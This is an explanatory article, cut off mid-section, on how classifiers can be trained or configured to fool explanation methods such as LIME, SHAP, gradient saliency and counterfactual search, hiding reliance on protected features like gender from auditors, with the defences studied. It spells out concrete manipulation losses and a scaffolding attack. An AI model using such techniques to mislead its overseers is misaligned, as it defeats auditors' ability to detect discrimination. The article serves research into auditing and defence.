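# Can models be trained to game formal and rule-based explanation methods?

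## Explanation methods, and what counts as gaming one

An explanation method is a procedure for describing why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Banks, courts and employers use models too complicated for a person to follow, and an explanation method gives them a short account in familiar terms, such as which facts about a loan applicant mattered most. Some models, such as small decision trees, need no separate method because a person can read them directly. For the rest, researchers have developed post-hoc methods, which are separate procedures that explain a model after it has been trained.

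Regulators, auditors and compliance departments use explanations of a model's decisions to decide whether to accept the model, reject it or send it back for correction. This practice, explanation-based oversight, often concerns protected features, which are inputs such as race or gender that the model is not allowed to rely on. It works only if an explanation that shows no problem is good evidence that the model has none. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on ways to make explanations misleading and ways to prevent this.

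### One refusal, explained in three ways

Suppose a lender's classifier scores each application from 0 to 1, and the lender approves those that score 0.5 or more. A woman who earns €24,000 a year, owes €9,000 and has held her job for four years scores 0.38, so the lender refuses her. An auditor suspects that the classifier uses gender.

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on the decision. For this applicant, the scores might be −0.12 for gender, −0.07 for debts, −0.05 for income and +0.02 for years in the job. They add up to −0.22, the difference between her 0.38 and the average applicant's 0.60, and gender accounts for more than half of it. For an image, the features are pixels and the attribution is a saliency map, a picture that marks the influential pixels.

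Two attribution methods recur in the research. LIME makes many altered copies of the application, collects the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results; the coefficients serve as the scores. SHAP borrows its formula from game theory. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the score of feature $j$ as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

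where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The score for gender is thus the change in expected output when gender becomes known, averaged over every order in which one could reveal the features. Common implementations estimate $v(S)$ by filling the unknown features with values from other people. Both methods therefore query the model about artificial applicants, and some of these are absurd, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. An input unlike any that the model meets in real use is an off-distribution input. The model returns an output for it all the same.

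Rule-based methods are the second family. A list of rules can act as a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complex one. For example, the list might refuse applicants whose debts exceed a third of their income, refuse any others who have held their job for less than a year, and approve the rest. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the model. If the model used gender and the surrogate captured this, one of the rules would apply only to women. Rules can also explain a single decision. Anchors, a widely used method, searches for conditions under which the model gives the same answer for nearly all similar inputs.

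A verified explanation is one whose defining property a solver or verifier has proved to hold for the model. The usual kind is the abductive explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take in a stated domain. For this applicant it might be "female, income €24,000, debts €9,000". With those three values, she would have been refused however long she had been in her job. Because the set is minimal, some man with the same income and debts would have got the loan.

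The auditor checks that gender has a score near zero, or that it is absent from the rules or the abductive explanations, depending on the family of methods.

### When a clean explanation counts as gamed

To game an explanation is to pass the overseer's test on explanations, through selection or optimisation, while the behaviour that the overseer wanted to exclude persists. That definition has three conditions, and all of them must hold:

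1. The explanation passes the test. The auditor finds no sign of gender among the reasons.
2. The excluded behaviour persists. Women still lose loans because they are women, whether the model reads gender itself or a proxy, meaning a permitted feature (part-time work, for example) that correlates with gender and can carry the same information.
3. The pass results from selection or optimisation. Somebody, or some automatic process, picked this model or this explanation from several candidates, and a clean explanation counted in its favour.

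Gaming an explanation method does not require intent to deceive, and optimising a model against the test is not enough to count as gaming. If a lender adjusts a classifier until gender drops out of the attributions, and this also removes gender's influence, the oversight has worked. To distinguish this lender from one that has only hidden the influence, an auditor needs evidence beyond the explanations, such as how the model treats men and women with similar finances.

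Explanations can also be wrong without anyone having gamed them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) describes a diagnostic model whose data include age and blood pressure but omit smoking. An explanation may then point to age when the real cause of the disease is smoking, even though the developer and the doctor both want the right answer. Random sampling causes another kind of unintentional error, since LIME can return different scores each time it runs. A lender who reruns LIME until gender gets a low score is using that randomness to game the explanation.

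Attacks on a single input are also a separate matter. Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani and colleagues with the first of them. The attacker changes an input $x$ in small steps to a near-identical $x'$, choosing each step to shift the explanation while keeping the predicted class the same. The model does not change, so if the auditor draws another applicant's file, its explanation will still show gender. In model manipulation, by contrast, the attacker replaces the model $f$ with a model $f'$ that gives nearly the same outputs on real data but different explanations throughout. In *SoK*, a systematisation of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger distinguish manipulation of inputs, of the model, and of the whole system that produces predictions and explanations. Gaming, as the term is used here, covers manipulation of the model and of the system. The distinction is not quite strict,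 because some input attacks use one perturbation that works on every input, and a lender that applied it to every file would in effect have altered its system.

### Who can do it

The model's builder has the most control, because they can change the training data, the architecture and the weights. Their main constraint is that the model must still do its job. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, a manipulated model needs either about the same accuracy as an unmanipulated one or the same pattern of mistakes, or it will fail the functional tests that precede deployment. The builder can still choose any outputs for off-distribution inputs without changing real decisions, because real applicants never produce such inputs. Scaffolding attacks exploit this by making a classifier behave one way on real inputs and another way on an explainer's artificial ones.

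Whoever chooses the explanation can game it without changing the model. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that this person may have no authority over the model. They describe three options: switch to another explanation technique, change the settings of the current one, or take advantage of methods that offer several answers or vary from run to run. To illustrate, they compare ten algorithms for generating counterfactual explanations, which name a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. Nine returned an answer. One of these changed only the bank-account entry, and another changed only the figure for other investments. A single algorithm changed the applicant's sex, but it also changed all thirteen other features, so its answer is poor evidence that sex mattered.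 A lender who wanted to avoid mentioning sex could offer any of the other eight answers, each of them technically correct. Fairwashing, which means presenting an explanation or surrogate that makes an unfair model look fair, can consist of simply choosing among such answers.

The last candidate is a training process that nobody directs to deceive. Some developers add a term to the training objective that rewards the model when its explanations match a target, for example when the saliency map for a photograph falls on the object and not on the background. They hope the model will stop relying on the background. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that this procedure closely resembles a deliberate attack on explanations, and ask whether the model learns to ignore the background or the developer has accidentally forged the explanations. Goethals and colleagues consider only providers who knowingly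 pick a self-serving explanation. The definition of gaming used here is wider, and can include an automatic search that keeps whichever model has the cleanest attributions, even if everyone involved is honest.

### Why the lender and the applicant want different explanations

Bordt and colleagues divide the settings where people ask for explanations into cooperative and adversarial ones. Debugging is cooperative because the engineers who produce and read the explanation both want a better model. A refused loan is adversarial because the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the bank, which supplies the explanation, would prefer a decision she can't contest. A loan refusal is also usually a single exchange, so the bank doesn't face the loss of trust that might deter it from misleading someone it dealt with repeatedly. The applicant has no good way to check the explanation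 she receives.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation, which makes conflicting interests matter more. They argue that the provider can steer the result through four choices, each defensible by itself: the explanation algorithm, its parameters, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary, and the reference data with which the algorithm compares the applicant. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could give quite different scores for a patient on whom the two models agreed. These are small demonstrations on simple data, and several rest on a handful of individuals. They show that the provider has discretion, but they don't measure how far a bank could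 push it.

In the running case, the choice of reference data can hide the effect of gender. Suppose the lender computes SHAP scores for the refused woman by comparing her only with other women. Every applicant in the reference data is then also a woman, so revealing her gender never changes the expected output. Each bracket in the formula for gender is zero, and so is the score, however heavily the model penalises women. The lender gets this result without changing the model or making an arithmetical error.

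Bordt and colleagues therefore conclude that examiners who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, using reference data they choose themselves. Popoola and Sheppard give a reason to be cautious about tests that look only at outcomes. In their hypothetical example, two applicants who differ only in their protected group both get the loan, although the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. Approval rates would not reveal this, but an examiner free to vary each applicant's debt figure could find it, so the example is a stronger objection to crude outcome statistics than to direct testing. The applicant is in a weaker position than either kind of examiner, because she usually cannot query the model and depends on what the lender sends her.

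### What the law requires

Two European Union laws give a refused applicant some claim to reasons. Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it allows them, gives the person a right to contest the result. A right "to obtain an explanation" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding on its own, and Bordt and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the GDPR contained no general right of that kind. The EU's Court of Justice has since read the regulation more generously. In late 2023 it held that a credit agency's automated score falls under Article 22 if a lender's decision depends heavily on it (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025, *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*,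 a legal opinion written in Austria). In February 2025, in case C-203/22, it held that Article 15 entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right for people significantly affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. They can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) kept that date and left Article 86 unamended, but it postponed the classification rules and requirements for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. On the text, the right therefore already applies, but the rules that determine which systems it covers do not, so it is uncertain how much an applicant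 can demand under it before December 2027.

### Three datasets that recur

Much of the experimental work on hidden discrimination uses the same few datasets about real people. COMPAS is named after a commercial program that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. It contains records of several thousand defendants in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, and the protected feature is usually race. German Credit describes 1,000 borrowers by 20 features covering credit history and personal circumstances. The model classifies them as good or bad risks, and researchers commonly treat gender or age as protected. Adult, also known as Census Income, comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender or race as the protected feature. A lender's real data would be far larger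 and messier, so an attack that succeeds on these datasets shows that an explanation method has a weakness, but not how often anyone exploits it.

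## Training a model to produce a chosen saliency map

Many saliency methods for neural networks rely on gradients. Suppose a network gives an image the score $f(x)$ for the class "elephant", where $x$ lists the brightness of every pixel. The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the score changes as pixel $j$ gets brighter and the other pixels stay the same. The simplest saliency map, the gradient map, displays these derivatives as a picture. It takes little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure used to adjust a network's weights during training, gives the derivatives for all pixels in a single pass.

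Other methods build on the same quantity. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature. Integrated Gradients averages each derivative along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's real and baseline values. Grad-CAM uses gradients from a late layer of the network, so its maps are coarser. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backwards through the network one layer at a time, and its basic version is closely related to gradient × input.

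A derivative at $x$ depends on what the model does at inputs next to $x$. An accuracy test measures only the outputs at the test inputs themselves, so two models can have identical test results and very different gradients. A builder who wants a particular saliency map can therefore train for it directly, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl\lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h^{t} \bigr\rVert^2$$

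Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong predictions. The second term measures the distance between $h_\theta(x_i)$, the explanation of the model's decision on training input $x_i$, and $h^t$, the explanation the builder wants to show. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the builder will give up for a closer match. Because the explanation is a function of the weights, ordinary gradient descent can reduce both terms together.

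### Retraining image classifiers

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) gave the first demonstration in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*. They fine-tuned three standard image classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In one version of the attack, the target explanation highlighted a frame around the edge of the picture, whatever the picture showed. A second version lowered the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third moved the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible from its original position. The most ambitious version swapped explanations between two classes. Given a composite image of an elephant and a fire engine, the retrained network was supposed to answer "elephant" while its saliency map highlighted the fire engine.

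They counted an explanation as fooled if it came close enough to the goal, using thresholds they set themselves. On 10,000 validation images, the edge-frame attack on Grad-CAM succeeded for 89% of images with VGG19, 97% with ResNet50 and 82% with DenseNet121. Against LRP, it succeeded for 88%, 83% and 27%, respectively. The swap was less reliable. When it targeted LRP, it worked on about 95% of test composites with VGG19 but only about a third with ResNet50. It almost never worked on DenseNet121.

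The original networks' first answer was correct for 72% to 76% of validation images. Retraining lowered that share by only 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the network and the attack, so a buyer who saw only the retrained model's accuracy would have no reason to suspect anything.

Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed which pixels DenseNet121 used, which would make its new map accurate. They corrupted pixels in order of their supposed importance and recorded how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they followed the original network's map, the retrained network's prediction deteriorated almost exactly as the original's had, so the retrained network was still using the old pixels. When they followed the retrained network's own map, its prediction deteriorated more slowly than when they corrupted pixels at random, so the new map highlighted pixels that were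 less useful than a random selection.

They also looked for easy ways to detect or prevent the attack. Adding random noise to the weights did not expose the retrained model, because its accuracy and its false maps held up about as well as the original model's accuracy. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs, did not prevent the attack either. SmoothGrad was much harder to fool. It averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input, so the attacker has to control the gradient over a whole neighbourhood and not just at one point. To get a convincing false SmoothGrad map from VGG19, they had to give up around 10 points of top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the right class is among the network's first five answers.

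Heo and colleagues applied the same method to the Adult income data. LRP assigned race and sex high importance in the original classifier and almost none after fine-tuning, while accuracy stayed essentially the same. They did not report the pixel-corruption test, or an equivalent, for this model. The example shows that a builder can remove race and sex from the explanation, but not how much the fine-tuned classifier still used them.

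### Hiding a protected feature

Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues, in *You Shouldn’t Trust Me* (2020), took up the protected-feature problem in more detail. Their attack doesn't need a complete target map. It penalises only the derivative for the protected feature $j$:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

Starting from an ordinary trained network, they ran 100 steps of optimisation with $\alpha = 3$ on Adult, German Credit, COMPAS and a bank-marketing dataset, and ranked the features by importance under six explanation methods. The table shows their results for gender on the Adult training data, averaged over ten networks with five hidden layers. Rank 0 is the most important feature and rank 13 the least.

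| Explanation method | Mean rank of gender before | Mean rank after | People with gender in the top five before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6.6 | 12.6 | 1,985 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 11.5 | 4,485 | 3.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.9 | 11.4 | 4,511 | 5.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2,904 | 0 |
| LIME | 4.4 | 10.6 | 4,029 | 28.6 |
| SHAP (approximated with gradients) | 4.5 | 12.0 | 3,821 | 0.1 |

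The penalty used only the plain gradient, yet gender dropped in the ranking under all six methods, including on held-out test data. The builder fooled LIME and SHAP without a scaffolding attack.

The manipulation degraded these models more than it had the image classifiers. For gender on Adult, test accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average, and predictions changed for about 10% of people. For race on COMPAS, accuracy also fell by 2.7 points, but 18% of predictions changed. An auditor with both versions would immediately notice that the decisions differed. Normally, though, the auditor sees only the modified version, and accuracy a few points lower doesn't look suspicious by itself.

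To check whether the modified networks still discriminated, Dimanov and colleagues compared them with networks trained on data in which everyone had the same value for the protected feature. The modified networks were more accurate, which suggests that they had not simply stopped using the feature. A network could use gender without this showing in the gradient because gender takes only two values, which the network treats as points on a numerical scale. The output can be flat around each point and still jump somewhere between them. The gradient for gender is then zero for every real applicant, even though changing "female" to "male" would reverse some decisions.

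That can't fully explain the result, though, because gender also fell to the bottom of the rankings produced by Integrated Gradients and the gradient-based version of SHAP. These methods add up derivatives along a path between two inputs, so they would usually detect such a jump when the inputs differ in gender. Many of these networks probably did use gender less directly. Any remaining unfairness could come through proxies, such as a marital-status field that distinguishes husbands from wives. Dimanov and colleagues measured unfairness between groups by three standard criteria and found no consistent change, with some models becoming less fair and others fairer. Only the models that still discriminated count as gaming the explanation.

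### Why the attack works on any classifier

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that these attacks do not depend on a peculiarity of the networks involved. They assume that real data lie on a curved surface $S$, called a manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of possible inputs. For example, a photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 numbers, but most combinations of 784 numbers look like static.

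Let $D$ be the number of input features and $d$ the dimension of $S$. The theorem states that for any classifier $g$ with bounded derivatives and any target map $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ such that

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(h_{\tilde g}(x)_i - h^t(x)_i\bigr)^2 \le \frac{d}{D} \qquad \text{for every } x \in S,$$

once one rescales all explanation scores to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The twin $\tilde g$ has the same training and test error as $g$ because it gives the same output on every real input. Its explanation is the one the builder chose, apart from an error of at most $d/D$.

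The proof works by counting directions. At any point of $S$, one can choose coordinates so that the first $d$ run along the surface and the remaining $D-d$ lead away from it. The outputs on the data determine the derivatives along the surface, so $g$ and $\tilde g$ must share them. Those outputs don't constrain the derivatives in the other directions, so the builder can set these to match the target. At most $d$ of the $D$ components then differ from the target, each with a squared error of at most 1, and dividing by $D$ gives the bound. Most of the technical work is joining the local constructions into a single smooth function. The result covers the plain gradient, gradient × input and the basic form of LRP.

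Two dimensions are enough to see the mechanism. Suppose every applicant in the data has $x_2 = k$, perhaps because $x_2$ is a field that the lender always fills in the same way. Take a model $g(x_1, x_2)$ and add a term:

$$\tilde g(x_1,x_2) = g(x_1,x_2) + c\,(x_2 - k)$$

The bracket is zero for every real applicant, so no output changes, but the derivative with respect to $x_2$ increases by $c$. If $x_1$ is gender and $g = 0.9\,x_1$, the original gradient is $(0.9,\ 0)$, which attributes the whole decision to gender. With $c = 90$, the gradient becomes $(0.9,\ 90)$, and gender accounts for about 1% of the total attribution.

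The example also shows a limit of the theorem. The builder cannot change the 0.9, because that derivative runs along the data. They can only make it look small beside a larger derivative, which works because explanation software commonly rescales the scores before displaying them. In two dimensions with $d=1$, the bound $d/D$ is one half, which hardly restricts the error. The bound is far smaller for images. Anders and colleagues used 30 dimensions to approximate the local shape of FashionMNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel pictures of clothing, which gives a bound of $30/784$, or about 0.04. The word "arbitrary" is nearly accurate for inputs with many redundant features, but much less so for a short loan application.

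A bank can create redundancy, however. Anders and colleagues describe a model that scores applicants by gender and income, with weights 0.9 and 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which in their synthetic data always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is then zero for everyone, the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender's share of the gradient falls from 90% to less than 0.1%. A person reading these three weights might wonder why income and taxes have such large, opposite effects, but a deep network has no such short list of weights to check.

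Nobody can write the twin down directly for a network, so they searched for it by training with a loss like the one at the start of this section. One term kept the new network's outputs close to the old ones, and the other rewarded explanations that resembled a picture of the number 42. On held-out images, the maps resembled a 42, with a structural similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy fell by at most about a quarter of a percentage point on the two simpler datasets, and by 0.4 to 0.9 points on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

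### Projecting the explanation back onto the data

If all the manipulation takes place in directions that lead away from the data, as in the proof, an auditor can remove it by discarding those directions. Anders and colleagues do this by projecting the gradient onto the tangent space of $S$, the set of directions in which real data vary near the input. In the two-dimensional example, real applicants vary only in $x_1$, so the projection keeps the first component and sets the second to zero. This turns $(0.9,\ 90)$ back into $(0.9,\ 0)$ for any choice of $c$.

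The same method works on the bank's model. Real applicants vary along two directions. One is gender, and the other is income and taxes together, with taxes rising by 0.4 for each unit of income. Projecting the original weights $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ onto these directions gives approximately $(0.90,\ 0.09,\ 0.03)$. Projecting the disguised weights $(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$ gives exactly the same result, and gender returns to 88% of the total. The theorem guarantees that any two models that agree on the data will have the same projected weights.

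But the auditor has to know the directions. In the loan example they follow from a tax rule, while in general the auditor must estimate them from a sample, and a small error can be serious. If the auditor puts the tax rate at 0.41, which is off by one percentage point, projecting the disguised weights gives about $(0.9,\ -8.5,\ -3.5)$, and gender's share drops to 7%. The error leaves a small part of a very large fake component in the explanation, and the builder chose how large that component is. The builder is constrained too, because if some applicants really did pay 41%, the extra term would change their scores noticeably and the model would no longer behave like the original. So the repair depends on whether the auditor knows the shape of the data about as precisely as the builder does, and it would be unwise to estimate that shape from data the builder supplied.

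Anders and colleagues had mixed success estimating these directions. For handwritten digits and clothing, they found an image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a flat surface through them. This failed on CIFAR10, where a photograph's nearest neighbours showed quite different things rather than slight variations of it. They then used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it, and derived the directions from the reconstruction. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for a dataset of very small images. Their proof that an autoencoder recovers the right directions assumes perfect reconstruction, and they have no proof for real autoencoders. They called the task expensive and challenging for ImageNet.

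They did test the repaired explanations against a builder who knew about the repair and trained the model to manipulate the projected maps directly. These maps changed much less than the unprojected ones, even when the attack gave more weight to the explanation term. This is better evidence for the repair than a test against the old attack would be, but it covers only small images.

### Misleading advice about how to reverse a decision

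Counterfactual explanations look harder to fake, because a refused applicant can check that the suggested change really does reverse the model's decision. The weak point is the search for it. Many algorithms start from the applicant's own data $x$ and adjust a candidate $x'$ in small steps to reduce

$$G(x,x') = \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-1\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

where $f$ is the model's estimated probability of approval and $d$ measures the size of the change. The search stops at the first minimum it reaches, which need not be the smallest change that would work. The model's builder controls $f$, and can therefore influence where the search stops.

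Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to exploit this in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*. They imagine an auditor who runs the search for refused members of two groups and compares the average size of the recommended changes. The builder wants these averages to look equal while secretly offering one group much easier terms, so training produces both a model and a small perturbation $\delta$. Searches that start from $x$ lead to large changes for everyone, whereas searches that start from $x+\delta$ lead to small ones. The builder adds $\delta$ only to the files of the favoured group. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year is enough.

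They tested four search algorithms on Communities and Crime, a dataset that lists 99 features of American communities and whether each has violent crime. The favourable outcome is a prediction of low risk, and the protected group consists of communities with a Black majority. With the best-known algorithm, by Wachter and colleagues, the audit found almost no difference in average cost between the protected group (35.7) and the others (35.3). Adding $\delta$, a small perturbation totalling 0.8 standard deviations over all the features, reduced the unprotected group's cost twentyfold, to 1.8. With the other three algorithms, costs fell by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. With one of those three, DiCE, the auditor would have had a clue, because the two groups' costs already differed by 7 points before the perturbation.

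The attack preserved accuracy in only some of the models, although Slack and colleagues describe it as causing no accuracy loss. The unmodified network was 81.2% accurate. Two of the manipulated networks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that, but another fell to 77.9%. The attack was also less effective on German Credit, where the search could use only seven numerical features. This fits the saliency results, where spare dimensions make manipulation easier.

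The most effective defence they tried was adding random noise to the starting point of the search. A new model trained to beat this defence reduced the cost only 1.2-fold, and its accuracy dropped to 75.3%. Starting from the average of all favourably classified cases hardly helped, as the cost still fell 17-fold. Searching over fewer features weakened the attack, as did using a smaller network, although the smaller network's accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%. They also call for counterfactual methods that guarantee the smallest possible change. The result would then no longer depend on the starting point, but this would not settle which explanation to show when several are valid.

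### Certified limits on how far an explanation can move

Noise and averaging make manipulation harder without ruling it out. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, wanted a proof. They ask how far the gradient explanation can move if somebody changes the network's weights, or the input, by no more than a stated amount. For weights, they call an explanation $\delta$-model-robust if, for every feature $i$,

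$$\max_{\theta \in M}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} - \min_{\theta \in M}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} \le \delta_i$$

where $M$ contains every network whose weights each lie within a given percentage of the original's, and $\mathcal{L}$ is whichever output or loss the explanation differentiates. In this notation $\delta$ is the permitted movement of the explanation.

To compute the limits, they replace each number in the network with an interval and carry the intervals through the forward pass, which produces the output, and the backward pass, which produces the gradient. For example, a tiny network's derivative might be the product of two weights, 2 and 3. If each weight can move by up to 2.5%, the first lies between 1.95 and 2.05 and the second between 2.925 and 3.075, so the derivative must lie between about 5.70 and 6.30. If the attacker's target explanation is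 far enough outside this interval, the attack is impossible.

The method is sound, meaning that the true range always lies inside the computed one. It is not complete, because the computed range can be much too wide, and the method may then fail to certify a stable explanation. It usually produced no useful certificate for ordinary networks. Wicker and colleagues therefore added the width of the intervals to the training loss, which pushes the network to behave more linearly near each input. With this training they obtained certificates on all six of their datasets. Accuracy did not fall on Adult or German Credit, but it fell by about 3% on chest X-rays and 5% on images of skin conditions. On handwritten digits it fell by 2% for every 0.01 increase in the permitted change to pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

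For the medical images, the certificates covered weight changes of up to 2.5%. Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee nothing beyond this range, and that in principle some network outside it always has a corrupted explanation. An overseer could use such a certificate to protect an approved model against later tampering, but not to detect whether the builder manipulated the model before submitting it, because the proof takes the submitted model's explanation as the reference.

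For the disguised loan model, the procedure would correctly prove that a misleading explanation is stable. The model's score before the final conversion to a probability is linear, so its gradient is the same for every applicant. The certificate for input changes would be perfect, because no change of input alters the explanation. If every weight could also vary by 2.5%, gender would still account for less than 0.1% of the gradient.

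The experiments on Adult and German Credit also concern a different threat from the one an auditor of a lender faces. The attacker is a user who alters the input so that gender appears among the five most important features, making the model look biased. In a second, more relevant experiment, Wicker and colleagues corrupted the training labels to favour one group. The gradients of networks with certified training showed the resulting bias more clearly than those of other networks. However, the trainer in that experiment was not trying to hide anything, and Wicker and colleagues recommend the method as a supplement to a full fairness evaluation.

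### Newer models and recent work

These results all date from 2019 to 2022 and concern networks that were small or already standard at the time. By 2026, researchers treated the basic finding as established. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, lists adversarial manipulation among the common failures of attribution methods and traces these failures to assumptions that users rarely see. It argues that every method makes such assumptions and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting them. A checklist would expose a lender who picked a convenient baseline, but it would be less useful against a manipulated model, because the lender could describe the explanation method completely and honestly.

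Running several explanation methods and looking for disagreement is an unreliable way to detect manipulation. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier study of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, so methods often disagree even on models that haven't been manipulated. Agreement is also weak reassurance, because the attack by Dimanov and colleagues lowered the apparent importance of gender under six methods at once.

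*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) extends the study of misleading heatmaps to CLIP, a widely used vision-language model that matches images with captions. CLIP's usual heatmap shows how closely the model's internal representation of each image patch matches a phrase such as "bench", rather than showing a gradient. The paper's attack, X-Shift, makes small changes to the pixels that move the patch representations towards a different phrase, such as "ground", while keeping the model's overall answer the same.

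Across three versions of CLIP and three image collections, the attack changed no predicted probability by more than 0.004, but the heatmaps changed by widely varying amounts. Babadi and Karimipour compared the highest-scoring patches before and after the attack, measuring overlap as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. On ImageNet the overlap was between 0.45 and 0.55, so roughly 62% to 71% of the highlighted patches stayed highlighted. On Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, 84% to 93% did. These results are too weak to support their conclusion that explanations "can be arbitrarily manipulated". Changes designed for one version of CLIP also affected the others, usually less strongly. Babadi and Karimipour credit the term that targets the heatmap, but in their measurements the heatmaps moved most when they left that term out, so it is unclear which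 part of the attack causes the movement.

X-Shift alters each image separately and doesn't change the model's weights. This is evidence that CLIP's heatmaps can change while its predictions stay the same, but it doesn't establish that a builder could retrain CLIP to give false heatmaps on every image, as Heo and colleagues did with older classifiers. The theorem of Anders and colleagues doesn't establish this either, because it covers gradient-based explanations and CLIP's patch map isn't one.

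## Models that recognise the explainer's test inputs

Gradient-based explanations require access to a model's weights. LIME and SHAP need only its outputs, so an auditor can use them on a model whose owner keeps the weights secret. However, both methods rely on artificial inputs, which a scaffolding attack exploits.

### How LIME and SHAP compute their scores

To explain a decision on an input $x$, LIME fits a linear model $g$ to the outputs of the model $f$ on altered copies of $x$. In the version discussed here, it makes each copy $z$ by putting all features on a common scale and adding independent random noise to each. It then gives the copy a weight $\pi_x(z)$ that shrinks with distance from $x$, for example $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance and $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Finally, it chooses the $g$ that minimises

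$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises explanations that use many features.

Kernel SHAP, the variant of SHAP that works with any model, follows the same plan but makes the copies differently. It keeps some of the applicant's features and replaces the rest with values from a background set, such as the centres of ten clusters of similar people in the training data. If there are $M$ features, a copy that keeps $s$ of them gets the weight

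$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

In the loan example, which has four features, the weight is 1/4 for copies that keep one or three features and 1/8 for copies that keep two. Under these weights, the fitted coefficients match the game-theoretic scores $\phi_j$ defined earlier. They also satisfy local accuracy, meaning that they add up exactly to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output on the background set. LIME's scores need not add up to any particular value.

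Both methods alter features without accounting for how the features depend on one another. LIME's noise can turn two previous convictions into 2.6, or make the length of a prison stay negative. SHAP's individual values are more plausible, but their combinations may not be. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of house sizes and prices. To explain an output for a large house, SHAP keeps the size and fills in prices from the background set, which creates many large houses with very low prices.

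### The scaffolding attack

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a company could exploit this. They first plotted real COMPAS records and LIME's altered copies together in two dimensions. The two groups formed visibly different clusters, which suggested that a standard classifier could tell them apart.

The attack combines the biased classifier $f$ that the company wants to use, an innocuous classifier $\psi$, and a detector that selects which classifier's output to return.

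$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if the detector labels } x \text{ as real}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

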